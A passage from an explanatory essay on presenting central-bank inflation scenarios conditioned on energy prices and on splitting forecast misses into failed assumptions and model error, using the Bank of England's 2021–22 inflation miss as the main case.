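All the numbers match the analyst's, and the footnote is true. But most people would conclude that the bank predicts 3.5%, although the analyst thinks energy prices are more likely to settle. The 3.5% branch is "central" only because its inflation rate is between the other two. The "range" is also wrong, because 2.0% and 6.0% are the averages for two of the branches, not limits. The word "energy" appears only in the annex, although energy prices are the main reason the branches differ.

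### A clearer version

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Headline | Inflation would be about 2% next year if energy prices settle, but 6% if they jump and wages follow |
| First sentence | If energy prices settle, which we think is the most likely of three cases, inflation would be about 2.0% next year, but it would be about 3.5% if they stayed high and 6.0% if they jumped again and wages followed. |
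| Chart title | Inflation next year under three assumptions about energy prices |
| Chart subtitle | Interest rates respond to inflation in each case |
| Chart lines (equal thickness, each with a shaded range) | "Prices settle (baseline)", "Prices stay high", "Prices jump, wages follow" |

| Case | Inflation next year | Range, four times out of five | Interest rate at year-end | Probability | Signs to look for by June |
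|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices settle (baseline) | 2.0% | 1.1–3.0% | 3.25% | 45% | Oil below $85 a barrel |
| Prices stay high | 3.5% | 2.6–5.0% | 4.0% | 35% | Anything else |
| Prices jump, wages follow | 6.0% | 4.4–6.9% | 5.5% | 20% | Oil above $110 and pay growth above 4.5% |

A note under the table would read: "The baseline is the most likely of the three cases, but we see a 55% chance that energy prices will not settle. We put the chance of inflation above 5% at about 18%."

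The 18% comes from the spread of outcomes within each branch. In the earlier version of this example with a survey, inflation passes 5% in 10% of the futures in which prices stay high and in 70% of those in which they jump. The total is (0.35 × 10%) + (0.20 × 70%) = 17.5%, which rounds to 18%.

The new headline is long, and a newspaper might cut everything after "settle". The shortened headline would still be accurate because it would include the condition.

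### Grounds for each choice

Experiments directly support only one of these choices and partly support another. The rest are based on what central banks and their advisers recommend or do, or on reasoning from past misreadings.

| Choice | Main ground |
|---|---|
| Condition in the same sentence as the number | Reasoning |
| Names that describe the cause | Reasoning |
| Stated status for the baseline | Institutional guidance |
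| Three branches, most likely first | Reasoning, with some guidance on the number |
| Lines of equal thickness | Reasoning |
| Ranges within branches | Experiments, though on single paths |
| Interest rate beside the inflation it goes with | Institutional guidance |
| Probabilities | Partly experiments; institutions disagree |
| Signs of which branch is unfolding | Institutional guidance |

A sentence can't state every condition, so the writer should choose the one that matters most and could easily fail. In the slides for the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026 Press Conference* (2026), the chart of projected inflation has the subtitle "Inflation projections conditional on a market-implied path for Bank Rate". Including that condition is good practice, but the energy assumption is on the previous chart. Energy prices then rose far above their assumed path, so anyone who saw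 only the inflation chart missed the condition that failed.

Readers know what to watch when a scenario is named after its cause, whereas names like "mild" and "severe" only rank the results. Readers still add their own ranking when scenarios are labelled with neutral letters, as analysts at Scotiabank did when they called the Bank's Scenario A "benign".

The Bank of England now calls its projection a reasonable baseline, which doesn't tell readers how likely it is. The fictional bank gives its baseline a 45% probability, so it is the most likely of the three cases but still probably won't happen.

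*The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) describes scenario analysis as a way to evaluate "a small number of distinct plausible future scenarios". Too many can be a problem, and economists at a debate on the Bank of England's reforms warned that scenarios could confuse its message (Central Banking, *Scenario analysis difficult to get right, say BoE watchers*). Three are enough here because each has a different cause and calls for a different interest rate. Putting the most likely case first and labelling it the baseline should make readers less likely to treat the middle one as the forecast, though nobody seems to have tested this.

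Lines of equal thickness suit this set because the baseline is only ten percentage points more likely than the next scenario. If the baseline had a 90% probability, a thicker line for it would be fair, because equal lines would make the other two scenarios look far too likely.

The evidence is strongest for the ranges, because fan charts did well in the Bank of England's chart experiment. But that experiment used one path at a time, and three overlapping fans may be harder to read. The ranges also have to be about the right width. Millard, in *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that the fan charts of his own institute, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, had some trouble capturing the distribution of its past errors.

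Bernanke recommended scenarios in which interest rates respond. Adrian (2026), in *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, similarly advises central banks to use specific scenarios to explain how policy would adjust, instead of promising a path for rates. In November 2026 the Bank of England said its policy rules implied much higher rates in the "adverse inflation" scenario than in the central projection, and rates in the "weaker demand" scenario that were similar at first and lower later. The fictional bank puts each rate in the same row as its inflation figure, which also makes it harder to combine figures from two different versions of a scenario, as Sky News did in April.

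Institutions disagree about whether to give probabilities, but readers who are given none may invent their own, as many did in the chart experiment. A bank that can't agree on probabilities should at least explain why it gives none, for example, "We give no probabilities because we have no reliable way to estimate how long the war will last."

Signs let people update their view before the next report. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) has a framework for monitoring second-round effects, and by November its committee was watching underlying pay, firms' pricing and slack in the economy. Writing the signs down also exposes gaps in a set of scenarios. For example, energy prices could jump without wages following, as seemed to be happening in Britain that autumn. The fictional bank counts that case as "prices stay high" so that its probabilities cover every possibility.

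### Whether the label removes accountability

If inflation turns out to be 4%, even economists who wrote up their scenarios clearly can excuse themselves by saying that their conditions did not hold. While Bernanke was working on his review, a contributor to Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, wrote that people who insist on calling their figures a scenario are just avoiding responsibility for their mistakes. The contributor called the distinction between scenarios and forecasts meaningless, arguing that every central bank forecast depends on assumptions and is therefore also a scenario.

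Taylor agrees that conditional forecasts are always "what-if" exercises. But if that is true, a central bank could make the same excuse for its main forecast, with or without scenarios.

The complaint still has some force because, as Hendry and Pretis (2023) note in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, people usually compare forecasts with outcomes but scenarios with a baseline. A scenario can therefore go unchecked even after the period it covers has ended. Adrian argues that scenarios can strengthen accountability, because when a central bank explains in advance how it would respond, people can compare its later decisions with that explanation. This comparison is a good test of the bank's policy, but it does not show whether its projections were any good.

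### Splitting a miss into two parts

A conditional projection can be scored fairly if its authors rerun it with the conditions that actually occurred. They keep the model and their other judgments as they were, and replace only the assumed paths. The miss then splits into two parts:

actual − published = (rerun − published) + (actual − rerun)

The first part on the right is the effect of failed assumptions. The second is the error that would have remained even if the authors had known the conditions in advance. This is often called model error, although it also includes mistaken judgments and shocks to variables not covered by the conditions.

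Suppose the fictional bank's baseline has inflation of 2.0%, but energy prices don't settle. The rerun with actual energy prices gives 3.2%. The table shows the split for two possible outcomes:

| | Inflation turns out high | Inflation turns out low |
|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Rerun with actual energy prices | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Actual inflation | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Total miss (points) | +2.1 | +0.1 |
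| From failed assumptions | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| From model error | +0.9 | −1.1 |

In the first case, the bank can fairly attribute a little over half of the miss to energy prices. In the second, the baseline looks almost perfect only because two large errors cancelled out, so a reader who simply compared it with the outcome would have given the bank credit for luck.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in September 2026, when British inflation was 0.4 percentage points above the Bank of England's July projection. The main reason was that fuel prices had risen when the Bank expected them to ease. But higher energy costs had spread to other prices less than the Bank expected, which partly offset the error, so the total miss understated the effect of the wrong assumption about fuel prices.

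The method also makes it harder to publish several branches and later point to the one that came closest. If all the branches come from one model and differ only in their conditions, rerunning any of them gives the same figure. In the third branch of the example, however, wages also react more strongly, so the bank would have to rerun the projection with both the normal and the stronger reaction and see which result was closer to the actual outcome. *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Millard, 2026) lists this kind of breakdown of past errors as one of four uses of scenarios.

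A rerun cannot check the projected gap between two branches, because only one future happens. Hendry and Pretis use a simulation to show how that gap can be wrong. A government changes a policy and its model projects a clear effect, but people change their behaviour in a way that cancels it, so the outcome is the same as if the government had done nothing. Testing whether a model was stable in the past, which Hendry also urged the Bank of England to do, can reveal a fragile model but cannot guarantee that a model will stay stable after a new kind of shock.

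### The inflation error of late 2022

In January 2026, partly in response to Bernanke's review, the Bank of England applied this method to its worst recent miss. In August 2021 the Bank had projected that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then return gradually to 2%. Inflation instead averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the projection for that quarter.

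Two of the main assumptions had been badly wrong. The gas price in the third quarter of 2022 was more than four times what the Bank had assumed. The Bank had also assumed, following financial markets, that its interest rate would rise by 0.45 percentage points, but it eventually raised the rate by 5.15.

Staff published two breakdowns of the miss. One is in the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). The other is in its technical companion by Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, who used a single model:

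| Source of the miss (percentage points) | Evaluation report | Abiry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | about 4 | 3.9 |
| World export prices, with their usual effect | almost 1 | – |
| Extra effect of world export prices | about 2 | – |
| World prices | – | 1.9 |
| Weaker pound | – | 0.4 |
| Other conditions, including interest rates | – | −0.5 |
| Everything else | about 1 | 2.5 |
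| **Total** | **8.2** | **8.2** |

On both counts, energy prices explain about half of the miss. Abiry and colleagues attribute 5.7 points, or about 70%, to failed assumptions of all kinds. The evaluation report attributes about 7 points to energy and other global factors, but that total includes some model error, as defined above. Staff estimate that world export prices raised British inflation by about 2 points more than the Bank's usual assumptions implied, because firms passed on costs faster and more fully than normal. Even if the Bank had known those export prices in advance, its model would have underestimated their effect. Failed assumptions therefore explain closer to 5 points.

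The energy figures may also make the 2021 forecast look better than it was. Both come from a recent version of the Bank's main model, which staff had revised after the surge to treat energy better. If the older model would have predicted less inflation from the same energy prices, the difference was an error in the model rather than in the assumed prices. The cleanest test uses the model as it was when the Bank made the forecast, though a newer model may better explain what caused the inflation.

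Interest rates also complicate the breakdown. The Bank raised them because inflation was high, so the increases were partly a result of the other errors. Abiry and colleagues acknowledge that fixing rates at their actual path removes this link. They also warn that other models would give different breakdowns.

Taylor defended the Bank on these grounds. He said that if it had known energy prices and other global factors in advance, it would have predicted much of their effect on inflation in 2022–24. Judging it without that allowance, he said, was like grading "this week's homework using last week's answer key". This defence is reasonable for the late 2022 forecast but much weaker for the period after the peak. Since mid-2021, inflation had been nearly 2 percentage points above the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts on average, and wage growth nearly 3 points above. Failed assumptions explain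 little of the inflation error. In several of those forecasts, the Bank had assumed that energy prices would fall more slowly than they did. Rerunning them with actual energy prices would have lowered projected inflation and made the error larger.

Staff think a likely cause is that wages and prices reacted to the initial surge more strongly and for longer than their models implied. In one model, these second-round effects were adding almost 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. Critics say the Bank could have tested for such weaknesses earlier. According to the Economics Observatory, when the Bank was challenged to try its model on data from the 1970s, when there was also a war and an energy crisis, it replied that this was "not relevant". Such a test might have shown how the model handled a shock as large as the invasion of Ukraine, though it could not have predicted the invasion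 itself.

So the method did not simply excuse the Bank, and news coverage reflected this. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reported that the Bank had acknowledged "systematic failures", while Central Banking's *BoE’s new forecast evaluation unpacks causes of errors* separated the global shocks from the later failure to model second-round effects fully. "Systematic failures" is harsh, because the Bank's inflation forecasts over the decade were about as accurate as those of outside forecasters, who faced the same shocks. Such a comparison is a useful second test, though it would not reveal a mistake that everyone made.

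### When the assumption was the mistake

Splitting a miss in this way can excuse forecasters too easily if they chose the assumption badly. Abiry and colleagues list flawed assumed paths among the sources of error that an evaluation should catch. But Bernanke recommended that staff highlight "particularly" the errors that do not come from unexpected changes in the usual assumptions, which could draw attention away from how the Bank chooses those assumptions.

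A second rerun can test the choice of assumption by using an alternative that was available at the time. Suppose the fictional bank took its energy prices from futures markets and projected inflation of 2.0%, but would have projected 2.7% if it had held energy prices at their level when it made the forecast. The rerun with actual prices still gives 3.2%. Of the 1.2 points due to failed assumptions, the bank could have avoided 0.7 by holding prices constant, but not the other 0.5.

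Critics can always find a better assumption afterwards, so the bank should publish the alternative alongside the original projection. The ECB did this in June 2026, when it also calculated inflation with constant energy prices. One comparison is not enough to show which rule is better. Futures prices were far too low in early 2022, but in August the Bank of England assumed that energy prices would stay near their record highs, and they soon fell. The Bank had also prepared a scenario based on futures, and switched its main forecast to futures in November.

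A poor assumption can even cause an error that the split counts as model error. Taylor argues that the Bank's market-based path for interest rates has recently been too high, partly because it includes compensation for risk. On Taylor's account, such high rates should have pushed projected inflation below 2%, but the forecasts kept it near the target by implicitly including extra demand. That demand never appeared, and inflation was repeatedly lower than projected. If actual interest rates were also lower than the assumed path, rerunning the forecast with them would raise projected inflation and increase the error that the split attributes to the model.
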